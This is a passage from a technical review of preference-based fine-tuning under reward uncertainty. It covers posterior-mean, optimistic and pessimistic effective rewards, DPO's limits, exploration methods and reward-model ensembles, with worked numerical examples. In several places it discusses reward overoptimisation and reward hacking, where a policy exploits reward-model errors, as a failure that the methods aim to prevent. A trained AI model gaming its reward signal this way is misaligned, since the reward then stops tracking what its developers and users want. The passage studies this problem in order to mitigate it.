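In the running example at β = 1, π_l gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02, so rejected answers are usually A. Preferred answers are B or C more often than rejected answers are. The source of an answer determines its label, so no rater is involved. In ordinary datasets, by contrast, people or a reward model usually judge answers from the same source. Several other methods assume that the target policy separates good answers from bad ones more sharply than the reference model does, and that the reference model does so more sharply than π_l. Won and colleagues connect their condition to this assumption.

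They tested the theorem on artificial data that met the condition by construction, and DPO came closer to the target policy than four other losses, including SimPO. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real preferences meet the condition. On real instruction-following datasets, they report that preferences fit the differential-information account better than the view that preferences directly reflect the target policy. They also report that a more spread-out differential-information distribution went with better general instruction-following and with falling probabilities for both answers in a pair, while a more concentrated one helped with factual questions.

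The account does not change what DPO estimates. Its theorem is about the policy that maximises the likelihood of the preferences when there is enough data to cover every answer. That much data would leave no uncertainty about the reward to average over, but a real dataset compares only a tiny fraction of possible answers.

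## Averaging over uncertain reward functions

Real preference data leave many reward functions plausible. Suppose we have a posterior over them, p(r|D), and want a policy that takes them all into account. "Marginalising over the reward" can mean at least four different calculations, which can produce very different policies. DPO approximates one of them, but only under favourable conditions.

### Expected reward depends only on the mean

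The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, and a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards of individual answers. Taking the posterior expectation of the RLHF objective therefore gives

E_{r|D}[Σ π(y)·r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·r̄(y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where r̄(y) is the posterior mean of the reward for answer y. This is the ordinary objective with r̄ in place of r, so its optimum is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̄/β).

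Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the corresponding result without a KL penalty, for agents that act over many steps. They inferred a posterior over reward functions from an expert's behaviour. Because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, the best policy for the posterior mean reward function also has the smallest expected shortfall from the best policy for the true one.

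The width of the posterior has no effect on this policy. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which applies the same result to robot planning, calls the method simple but says that it disregards uncertainty. Disregarding uncertainty does no harm when the goal is to maximise average reward and the decision must be made now, since an even chance of 0 or 4 is worth as much as a certain 2. It becomes a problem if the agent can learn from the outcome, or if its designer has reason to distrust the posterior.

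### Four calculations from one posterior

In the running example, let A and B have known rewards of 0 and 1, and let C's reward be 0 or 4 with equal probability. Its mean is still 2. There are four natural ways to use this posterior:

- Mean reward: replace each uncertain reward with its posterior mean.
- Averaged pseudo-likelihood: average exp(r/β) over the posterior and multiply it by π_ref. This is equivalent to giving each answer an effective reward of β·log E[exp(r/β)].
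- Averaged policies: find the optimal policy for each reward function, then average the probabilities that these policies give to each answer.
- Pessimistic reward: guard against low values by using an effective reward of −β·log E[exp(−r/β)].

The table shows the results at β = 1. The last column gives the posterior expectation of the RLHF objective.

| Calculation | Effective reward of C | P(A), P(B), P(C) | Expected objective |
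| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean reward | 2.00 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Averaged pseudo-likelihood | 3.33 | 0.14, 0.19, 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Averaged policies | 2.37 | 0.24, 0.33, 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Pessimistic reward | 0.67 | 0.37, 0.51, 0.12 | 0.64 |

C's probability ranges from 0.12 to 0.66, although the evidence and the reference model are the same in every row. The mean reward has the highest expected objective by construction.

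The optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.07 if C's reward is 0 and 0.79 if it is 4, so the averaged policy gives C a probability of 0.43. Thompson sampling, an old method for acting under uncertainty, draws one reward function from the posterior and follows the optimal policy for it, so over many draws its answers have this averaged distribution.

The mean-reward policy is also an average of the optimal policies, but on a logarithmic scale. The odds of C against A are 0.17 under one optimal policy and 9.1 under the other. Their geometric mean, 1.23, is the odds under the mean-reward policy.

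The differences grow as β approaches zero. In this limit, the policy always answers C under the mean reward or the averaged pseudo-likelihood and always answers B under the pessimistic reward, while the averaged policy splits evenly between B and C.

### Why averaging the pseudo-likelihood rewards uncertainty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both effective-reward formulas. For the optimistic one they start from the "optimal" event O from control as inference, with P(O = 1 | y, r) = exp(r/β) and rewards shifted so that none is above zero. Averaging over the unknown reward gives

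P(O = 1 | y) = E[exp(r(y)/β)].

Bayes' rule then gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y)·E[exp(r(y)/β)]. To write this in the usual form, π_ref·exp(r̃/β), the effective reward has to be

r̃(y) = β·log E[exp(r(y)/β)].

The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality r̃ is never below the mean. Of two answers with the same mean reward, the more uncertain one therefore tends to get the higher effective reward. The effect is easiest to see for a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance σ², where E[exp(r/β)] = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

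r̃ = μ + σ²/(2β).

With a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, uncertainty alone adds 5 to the reward.

This is the optimism bias that Korbak described for agents in unpredictable environments. Uncertainty about the reward function brings it to language models too.

The bias arises because conditioning on O = 1 changes both the choice of answer and the beliefs about the reward. After conditioning, a reward function's probability is proportional to p(r|D)·Z(r), where Z(r) is the normalising constant of its target distribution. In the example, Z is 1.52 if C's reward is 0 and 6.88 if it is 4. The probability that C is worth 4 therefore rises from 50% to 82% without any new comparisons or scores. Averaging the two optimal policies with these weights gives C its probability of 0.66.

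*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same fault in agents that are unsure what state an action will lead to. Exact inference makes lucky transitions seem more likely than they are. The usual remedy is variational inference with the beliefs about the environment held fixed, which is how Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats environments with random transitions. We can do the same for an uncertain reward. If beliefs about r stay at p(r|D), Jensen's inequality gives

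log P(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r̄(y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref).

The right-hand side is the objective for the mean reward, divided by β. Control as inference therefore gives the same result as using the expected reward when we don't treat "this answer is optimal" as evidence about the reward function.

Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic formula the Bayesian-optimal way to use an uncertain reward model under this likelihood, if robustness is not a concern. It is the correct result of conditioning on O, but not the best decision for someone who wants high expected reward. In the example, its expected objective is 0.56, the lowest of the four. Hahami and colleagues also note that the likelihood is only informal for a Gaussian reward, because a Gaussian has no upper limit and so no shift can turn exp(r/β) into a probability.

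The optimism comes from the exponential, not from averaging itself. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer as "good" if a rater would prefer it to some reference answer, which under the Bradley–Terry model has probability σ(r(y) − r(y_reference)). The paper uses this probability with a single learned reward, but we can also average it over a posterior. With B as the reference answer, C is good with probability 0.27 if its reward is 0 and 0.95 if it is 4, for an average of 0.61. If its reward were certain to be 2, the probability would be 0.73. Here uncertainty lowers the policy's probability for C from 0.19 to 0.16.

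The logistic function has this effect because it flattens out near 1, so C gains less from a reward of 4 than it loses from a reward of 0. If the reference answer has a reward as high as 5, the effect reverses, and C's average chance of being good is 0.14, compared with 0.05 if its reward were certain to be 2. Whether uncertainty helps or hurts an answer therefore depends on the likelihood the designer chooses.

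### Guarding against low rewards

For the pessimistic formula, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces the posterior p for an answer's reward with a worse distribution Q. The adversary pays a cost for moving away from p, so the effective reward is

min_Q { E_Q[r] + κ·KL(Q‖p) }.

This is the RLHF objective with its sign reversed and a distribution over rewards in place of the policy, so the same algebra solves it. The adversary chooses Q ∝ p·exp(−r/κ), and the minimum is −κ·log E[exp(−r/κ)]. In the running example at κ = 1, the adversary raises the probability that C is worth 0 from 50% to 98%. The average reward falls to 0.07 and the penalty for changing the distribution is 0.60. Their sum, 0.67, is C's effective reward.

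For a Gaussian posterior the result is μ − σ²/(2κ), the mirror image of the optimistic formula.

The coefficient κ has a different job from β. β controls how far the policy may move from the reference model, while κ controls how far the adversary may move from the posterior. Hahami and colleagues set κ = β for simplicity but say that the two need not coincide. With β fixed at 1, C's probability depends strongly on κ:

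| κ | Effective reward of C | P(C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 0.24 |
| Approaching infinity | 2 | 0.34 |

Setting κ = β makes the variance penalty oddly large when the KL penalty is weak. At β = 0.05, an answer whose reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 loses 10 points of reward. The policy divides this by β again, so the answer's log odds fall by 200. The form of the variance penalty follows from Hahami and colleagues' derivation, but its coefficient, 1/(2β), depends on κ = β, which they assumed for convenience. They present this coefficient as a principled default that avoids tuning another setting.

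Their formula also connects three existing rules for combining an ensemble, which is a set of reward models that score the same answer. Averaging the scores corresponds to a very large κ, and taking the lowest score corresponds to a very small one. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean is exact for a Gaussian posterior. For other posteriors it is only the start of a series,

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2κ) + m₃/(6κ²) − …,

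where m₃ is the third central moment, which is negative when a few low values stretch the distribution downwards.

Cutting the series short can give very inaccurate results. C's reward has a variance of 4, so the Gaussian formula gives an effective reward of 0 at κ = 1, but the exact value is 0.67. At κ = 0.5 the formula gives −2, although C's reward cannot be below 0. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with ten reward models, where eight score a suspect answer highly and two flag it. They still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles. With five models, the variance estimate already has a relative error of about 71%, and estimates of the later terms are worse.

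None of this explains why a Bayesian should be pessimistic at all, but *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where pessimism seems sensible. A designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered, so the written reward is unreliable there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, infer a posterior over the true reward, and plan cautiously. Their robot goes around the lava, whereas one that simply maximises the written reward drives through it.

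A better prior could produce the same behaviour without pessimism. If the robot's prior gave unfamiliar terrain a high probability of being bad, the mean reward for lava would be low, and the robot would avoid it just by maximising expected reward. Pessimism is thus partly a substitute for prior knowledge that is hard to write down. It can also reflect a belief that the posterior is too narrow or has the wrong mean.

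### The missing constant matters again

The constant that preference data leave undetermined cancels for the mean reward and for averaged policies, as it did for DPO. It can still affect the two exponential formulas, because each possible reward function can have a different constant.

The running example has two possible reward functions for A, B and C, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4). Subtracting 4 from every reward in the second gives (−4, −3, 0), which predicts the same preferences and has the same optimal policy, so no comparison could detect the change. But C's reward is now 0 in both functions, while the rewards of A and B are uncertain. As a result, C's probability falls from 0.66 to 0.12 under the averaged pseudo-likelihood and rises from 0.12 to 0.66 under the pessimistic formula.

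Wang and colleagues warn that any non-linear transformation of a Bradley–Terry reward is sensitive to this constant. They remove the problem by measuring each reward relative to a reference answer to the same prompt. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) requires the average reward under a fixed "calibration" distribution to be zero. In the example, using the reference model as that distribution gives C a probability of 0.61 under the averaged pseudo-likelihood and 0.15 under the pessimistic formula.

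All of these conventions are workable, but each adds an assumption. With preference data, saying that an answer has an uncertain reward means little until we specify which answer or average has a fixed reward.

### When DPO approximates the posterior mean

DPO chooses the reward gap that makes the observed comparisons most probable, while maximising expected reward requires the posterior mean of the gap. These two values are close when many comparisons give mixed results, because the data outweigh the prior and the posterior is narrow and almost symmetrical.

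In the earlier case where raters preferred B to A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the maximum-likelihood gap was 0.99 and DPO's optimum at β = 1 had odds of 1.35. With a standard normal prior, the posterior mean is 0.96 and the mean-reward policy has odds of 1.30.

A smaller β requires a narrower posterior, because the policy divides every reward gap by β. At β = 0.1, the same small difference between the two estimates makes DPO's odds about 45% higher than the mean-reward policy's.

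The approximation fails completely when every comparison of a pair agrees. DPO's optimal gap is infinite after one comparison and still infinite after ten, whereas the posterior mean under the same prior rises from 0.41 to 1.71. Stopping training early keeps DPO's gap finite, but its size then depends on the learning rate and training length as well as the evidence.

Rarely compared answers cause a milder form of the same problem. Two or three labels can move the maximum-likelihood estimate a long way, but they move the posterior mean only a little.

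DPO's loss gives no estimate for an answer outside the data, as the previous section showed, but the answer's reward still has a posterior mean. Suppose the only data are the 100 comparisons of A and B, and each answer's reward has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/2, so the gap between any two rewards has a prior variance of 1. C's posterior mean is then 0, and at β = 1 the mean-reward policy gives C a probability of 0.10.

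A neural network trained with DPO does give C some probability, since training on A and B also changes the weights that determine C's probability. This can work well when many comparisons involve the same feature. Thousands of pairs from different prompts might show how much raters value conciseness, even if each pair is labelled only once. The relevant posterior is then over the value of conciseness, and it can be narrow. But the value of a feature that rarely varies within pairs remains uncertain however large the dataset is.

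Mei and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same dependence for a pessimistic relative of DPO. When rewards are linear in known features, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons, if the comparisons cover the features of the answers the best policy would give. They do not prove such a guarantee for standard DPO, and they note that neither DPO nor IPO implements pessimism.

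DPO approximates posterior expected reward when the data are plentiful and mixed, but averaging over the posterior also makes the least difference then. For datasets with one label per pair, any resemblance between DPO's implicit reward and the posterior expected reward has to come from how the network generalises and when the developer stops training.

### Predicting a choice differs from maximising reward

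Uncertainty also changes what a posterior predicts about the next comparison. Suppose that the gap d between two answers has a Gaussian posterior with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Putting the mean into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a preference probability of σ(2), or 0.88. The correct prediction averages the probabilities instead:

E[σ(d)] ≈ 0.78.

Averaging the preference probability over the possible reward gaps gives a lower prediction than using the mean gap of 2, because gaps above 2 can raise the probability by at most 0.12, while gaps below 2 can reduce it by much more. In the running example, where C's reward minus A's is either 0 or 4, the prediction is 0.74 rather than 0.88.

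A single gap of about 1.25 would also predict 0.78. That makes it the best single gap for predicting choices, but a gap of 2 is best for maximising expected reward. DPO has to use the same gap for both, because the implicit reward it fits to the raters' choices also determines how far the policy moves. At β = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the reference model's odds by 7.4, and a gap of 1.25 by only 3.5.

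This limits what we can learn from testing DPO on held-out preference pairs. Well-calibrated predictions would show that the implicit rewards are good substitutes for the averaged preference probabilities. They would not show that the policy maximises expected reward, and where uncertainty is large, good calibration would suggest that the policy does not.

### The objection from reinforcement learning

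*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises a broader objection to the framework in Levine's tutorial, often called "RL as inference". In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know its environment and has to learn about it by acting. The framework assigns each action a probability of being optimal that grows exponentially with its expected reward. This probability depends only on the posterior mean, so it need not resemble the actual probability, given the data, that the action is best.

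The first example has N actions, and only the reward of action 2 is unknown. Action 2 either always gives +2 or always gives −2, with equal prior probability. Action 1 gives 1, and all the others give slightly less than 1. An agent that tries action 2 once then knows which action is best.

Each method's regret is the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew from the start whether action 2 was good. The best possible strategy is to try action 2 immediately. This loses nothing if the action is good and 3 if it is bad, so its average regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling has an average regret of 2, because it tries action 2 only when it draws the favourable case. Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the "RL as inference" family, has a regret that grows in proportion to N at its best setting, but typically exponentially.

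Soft Q-learning does badly because action 2 has an expected reward of 0, while every other action has an expected reward of about 1. With 100 actions and a temperature of 0.2 (equivalent to β with a uniform reference policy), it chooses action 2 about once in 15,000 attempts. Lowering the temperature makes this rarer.

K-learning repairs the framework with a small change. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, derived it by giving the agent an exponential utility function that favours uncertainty about its own estimates. An uncertain value X is then worth as much to the agent as a certain payment of

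τ·log E[exp(X/τ)],

where τ is the temperature. This is the averaged pseudo-likelihood formula with τ in place of β. In the example it values action 2 at 1.86 when τ = 0.2, and the agent chooses that action 43% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues report a regret of at most 2.2 for K-learning, whatever the number of actions.

The expectation covers only uncertainty that more data would remove. In O'Donoghue's example of a biased coin, repeated tosses reveal the bias but never make the next toss predictable, and an agent gains nothing by seeking out that kind of randomness. In practice, K-learning adds a bonus inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried an action, so the optimism fades as the agent learns.

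The difference is larger in problems that require several steps. In DeepSea, an agent moves down a square grid, going left or right at each step. Going right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, so the agent has to go right every time to find it. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that Thompson sampling and K-learning handled large grids, while the time soft Q-learning needed grew exponentially with the size of the grid. The results were similar when they used small neural networks and represented uncertainty with an ensemble of 20.

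*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) shows that an agent can act badly even when it knows the correct probability that each action is optimal, if it samples from that probability separately at each step. In its example, an agent walks along a chain of L states whose last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each step gives a tiny negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point. Walking on is optimal with probability 1/2 at every state. An agent that makes a new random choice at each state with that probability will nearly always leave before the end and needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach it, even though leaving partway is never optimal for either value of the final reward.

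An agent that has already taken a step should therefore condition on the beliefs that made the step worthwhile. This reduces the expected number of attempts to two, the same as for Thompson sampling, which keeps one sampled policy for the whole walk. Similarly, averaging policies for a language model requires averaging the probabilities of complete answers. Averaging the next-token probabilities separately at each position can produce an answer that starts in a way one reward function favours and ends in a way that only another favours.

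Computing the correct probabilities is usually infeasible, so Tarbouriech and colleagues propose an approximation called VAPOR, which adjusts optimism and entropy separately for each state and action. K-learning is close to a special case of VAPOR that uses a single temperature for all states and actions. On DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than both K-learning and Thompson sampling. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version matched a standard agent's peak score with about half as much experience. When that agent was given an ordinary entropy bonus, the simplified version matched its peak score with about two-thirds as much experience.

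These experiments support the objection for problems where exploration is the main difficulty. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that "RL as inference" algorithms can perform extremely well on other problems. The objection also applies to KL-regularised fine-tuning, because its target distribution treats the reward as exact.

### Optimism needs a chance to learn

K-learning and the averaged pseudo-likelihood use the same formula. It fixes a problem in K-learning but causes one in the averaged pseudo-likelihood, because the two settings differ in what happens after the agent acts.

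In the example with one unknown action, trying action 2 has an expected reward of 0, which is 1 less than the safe choice. But the agent sees the result. If action 2 turns out to be worth 2, the agent earns 1 more than the safe choice in every later round, and if not, it returns to action 1. Over more than three rounds, the expected gain exceeds the initial loss. Optimism is a simple way to make an agent give up immediate reward for information without calculating what the information is worth. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, O'Donoghue (2023) also tunes the temperature during training to minimise an upper bound on regret, so that the agent is no more optimistic than it needs to be.

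A policy that trains against a fixed reward model gets no such information. The reward model's uncertainty about C stays the same however often the policy answers C, so the bonus never shrinks. In the running example, the policy keeps choosing C 66% of the time and loses 0.21 of the expected objective on every prompt without gaining any evidence. The loss is likely to be greater in practice, because an optimistic bonus pushes the policy towards text the reward model is most uncertain about. This tends to be unfamiliar text, where the reward model's mistakes are also hardest to notice.

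Preference training falls between these cases when people keep labelling new answers as the policy changes. Mei and colleagues handle both situations with one method. They fit a reward function to the comparisons and add a term based on how highly the best policy would score under that function. When new labels keep arriving, the term has a positive sign and favours reward functions that allow high scores, which encourages optimism. When the dataset is fixed, they reverse the sign to penalise those functions.

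They tested this on a simulated problem with ten possible answers and averaged the results over 50 runs. When new labels kept arriving and the term had a suitable strength, the optimistic version lost slightly more reward than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. With a fixed dataset, the pessimistic version came consistently closer to the best policy. The problem is tiny, but the results match the theory in both settings.

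Whether such a term produces any optimism again depends on the missing constant. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under the usual KL penalty, a bonus for reward functions with a high best score does not change the resulting policies. The best score is β·log Z. In DPO's version of the reward, Z is always 1, so the bonus is zero for every reward function. In the version by Mei and colleagues, the calibration distribution fixes the constant, so the best score differs between reward functions and the bonus pushes the policy away from answers common under that distribution.

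## Training methods that use reward uncertainty, and how well they work

The calculations in the previous section start from a posterior over reward functions. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a language model, so developers use a substitute that is easier to compute, such as the disagreement among several reward models. The results depend on how good the substitute is as well as on the formula for the effective reward.

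### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in data order and in the random initial weights of the layer that outputs the reward. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the five scores into a single reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

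A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. It labelled pairs of answers to train much smaller reward models, then judged the results. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest effective reward. With n up to 12,500 and clean labels, all three rules (the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty) improved the final score by about 30% over a typical single reward model. With noisy labels the improvement reached about 75%, but selecting answers by the mean led to overoptimisation, while the other two rules avoided it.

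In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it unless a KL penalty was added. A penalty with β = 0.01 was enough to prevent it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required β = 0.2, and the final score was clearly lower.

A variance coefficient of λ = 0.5 worked best in the best-of-n tests. This corresponds to κ = 1 in the pessimistic formula, where κ limits how far the imagined adversary can move from the posterior. Setting κ equal to β = 0.01, as Hahami and colleagues propose by default, would give λ = 50.

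### Why the ensemble mean can overoptimise

The ensemble mean failed on noisy labels, which may seem odd because a policy that maximises posterior expected reward needs only the posterior mean. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) saw the same failure on a summarisation task. Training on the mean of five reward models still caused significant overoptimisation, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of their rewards from that mean eliminated it.

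The likely explanation is that the mean of an ensemble is not a posterior mean. Each member is fitted by maximum likelihood, so when all comparisons of a pair of answers agree, a flexible member pushes the reward gap between them towards infinity, as DPO does. The ensemble's average gap then also grows towards infinity, while the posterior mean stays finite. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members, but it doesn't shrink poorly supported rewards towards a prior, and optimisation favours answers whose rewards are too high.

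Penalising disagreement within an ensemble partly makes up for the ensemble's missing prior. These experiments compared pessimism with using the ensemble mean, so pessimism's success is weak evidence against maximising posterior expected reward.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take five times the memory and computation of one. Zhai and colleagues reduced both with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the pretrained weights fixed and learn small corrections to them. For their Llama2-7B ensemble, they trained only 1.25% as many parameters as the model contains.

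Ordinary adapters were too similar to one another. Their disagreement rose quickly early in training and then hardly distinguished good answers from those of an overoptimised policy. Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the adapters' weight matrices to be linearly independent. With this term, disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

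On a dataset of helpful dialogue, the reward model's accuracy rose from 68.5% for a single model to 71.0% with ordinary adapters and 72.0% with diverse ones. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.515 to 0.485. This is still more than twice the error of 0.22 that a model would have if it were right 72% of the time and always reported 50% confidence.

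In other ensembles, the members share almost the whole network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives each member its own linear output layer, trains these layers together with the shared network, and uses the lowest of the members' scores. It cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that separate output layers improved calibration considerably, but that better calibration correlated only weakly with performance on summarisation.

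*RewardUQ* describes an ensemble of small networks on top of a pretrained model, trained with two terms added to the usual loss. The first keeps each network close to its own random starting weights, so that the networks' predictions can still differ where there are no data. The second penalises the square of the summed rewards of the two answers in a pair. This fixes the additive constant in each network's rewards, which comparisons leave undetermined and which would otherwise add meaningless differences between the networks.

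*RewardUQ* compares ensembles with Bayesian methods and finds that model size and initialisation matter most. Most earlier work started from generic pretrained models and could have done better with models already tuned to predict rewards. The choice of uncertainty method therefore seems to matter less than the quality of the underlying reward model.

### A Bayesian last layer

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) examines whether developers can add an uncertainty estimate to any trained reward model without using an ensemble. One way to do this is to keep the network's features fixed and compute an approximate posterior over the last layer's weights.

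Take the first section's reward w·h(y), with features h(y) and a prior variance of s² for each weight. Let Δh be the difference between the features of two compared answers, and p the fitted probability that the rater prefers the first. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, with covariance

Σ = (I/s² + Sum of p(1 − p)·Δh·Δhᵀ over all comparisons)⁻¹,

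where I is the identity matrix. The variance of the reward gap between two new answers is then Δhᵀ·Σ·Δh. Each comparison reduces uncertainty only about the features in which its answers differ, and it does so most when the outcome was hard to predict.

For a single comparison of A and B with a prior variance of 1 on the gap, the approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.90, while the exact value is 0.91. After 100 comparisons, of which B wins 73, the standard deviation falls to 0.22. Hahami and colleagues favour this construction because it needs only one pass through the network and its posterior is Gaussian, which makes the variance-penalty formula exact.

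This method is the closest of those covered here to a real posterior over reward functions, but it treats the features as certain. If the network assigns identical features to a correct answer and a fluent wrong one, the estimated reward gap between them is zero, with zero variance.

### A reward model that predicts its own spread

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a single network, PURM, to output a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer's reward. The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is the average of σ(z), where z is Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². They estimated this average by random sampling and fitted the network by maximum likelihood.

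The fitted spread is not a posterior. Reducing it makes a label more probable if the network already predicts that label correctly, and increasing it does so if the prediction is wrong. A flexible network can therefore become certain after one comparison that it predicts correctly. A label on one pair also can't determine the mean and the spread separately, because a large, uncertain reward gap and a smaller, exact one can give the same preference probability. *RewardUQ* classes such models as measuring noise in the labels, which more data would not remove.

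Sun and colleagues flipped a growing share of the training labels to test whether PURM's uncertainty responds to label noise. The uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong and then fell, as it should, because labels that are nearly all reversed are consistent again. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat. Disagreement within a five-member ensemble did not follow the label noise and was similar across all the domains.

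To penalise uncertain answers, Sun and colleagues subtracted 10u from the mean reward, where u measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers. Two distributions with standard deviations of 1 overlap by 0.88 if their means differ by 1, but by 0.14 if they differ by 4. An answer with an unusually high reward can therefore get a smaller penalty than an average one with the same spread, even though an unusually high reward may be a sign of reward hacking.

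PURM nevertheless gave the best results when used to train Qwen2.5-3B with PPO. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers against GPT-4o's, and the model won 14.6% of the time before PPO training.

| Reward used in training | Training steps until peak | Peak win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
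| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline in quality but hardly raised the peak, a much weaker result than Coste and colleagues reported. With the penalty set to zero, PURM performed about as well as a single reward model, so its gain came from the penalty. Drawing each reward at random from the predicted distribution, which amounts to maximising the mean with added noise, also did worse than the penalty. A penalty five times as strong stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy.

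### Distilling a reward model into the policy

The methods so far need reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring an explicit reward model into DPO-style training instead. For any two answers, they minimise

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β·log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) + β·log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)))².

The loss trains the policy's implicit reward gap between two answers to match the reward model's gap. It provably has the same optimum as RLHF with that reward, provided that the training data can include every pair of answers. If the reward model scores one answer one point above another, the policy's gap stops at 1, whereas DPO's can grow without limit. This limit comes from the reward model, which has finite outputs and which developers can regularise separately.

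A single reward model can still be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also use a family of them. They look for the policy that maximises the worst-case improvement over the reference model across the family, after subtracting the KL penalty. Comparing with the reference model cancels the undetermined constant in each reward.

The rule in their theorem selects, from the optimal policies for the individual rewards, the one with the smallest forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). This choice is right if the family contains every weighted average of its members, but it can be wrong if the family is a short list of separate models. If the family in the running example consists of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4), and β = 1, the rule selects the optimum for (0, 1, 0), which gives C a probability of 0.07. If C is worth 4, that policy scores 0.02 below the reference model. The policy with the largest guaranteed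 improvement gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, and scores 0.11 above the reference model under either reward. It leaves C as likely as it was under the reference model, because the two reward functions disagree only about C.

In practice, Fisch and colleagues take the smallest distillation loss over the family for each batch of data and add a forward KL penalty. They tested this on summarisation, using a reward model in place of human raters. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The reward model generally gave higher scores to longer summaries.

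When the longer summary was preferred at most half the time, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and distilling a family of five reward models generally worked best. When it was preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. DPO with the forward KL penalty but no distillation did no better than the distillation methods.

The gains from distillation were small on helpful dialogue with no artificial bias. The DPO policy beat the supervised fine-tuned model 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the policy distilled from one reward model and 65.8% for the policy distilled from the family of reward models. When the DPO policy and the policy distilled from one reward model were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time. Distillation therefore helps mostly when the preference data are misleading.

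### Posterior samples from reweighted comparisons

An ensemble can approximate a posterior more closely if each member fits a differently perturbed version of the data and the prior. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Bayesian bootstrap. Each fit keeps each comparison from the original dataset with probability 0.6 and each newly collected one with probability 0.75. The method also shifts the centre of the prior by a random draw, then computes the MAP estimate and treats it as a posterior sample.

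With one comparison of A and B and a standard normal prior on the gap, keeping the comparison 60% of the time gives samples with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.92. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.91. The standard deviation of the samples is about right, but their mean is too low because the procedure discards the comparison the other 40% of the time.

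Agnihotri and colleagues explore by drawing two reward functions from the posterior, computing the best policy for each, and asking a rater to compare how the two policies behave. This is a form of Thompson sampling, and new labels gradually narrow the posterior. Their method had lower regret than two earlier algorithms on two small control tasks, and it produced images with higher rewards than one of those algorithms on a text-to-image task. They did not test it on language models.

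### Pessimism without a reward model

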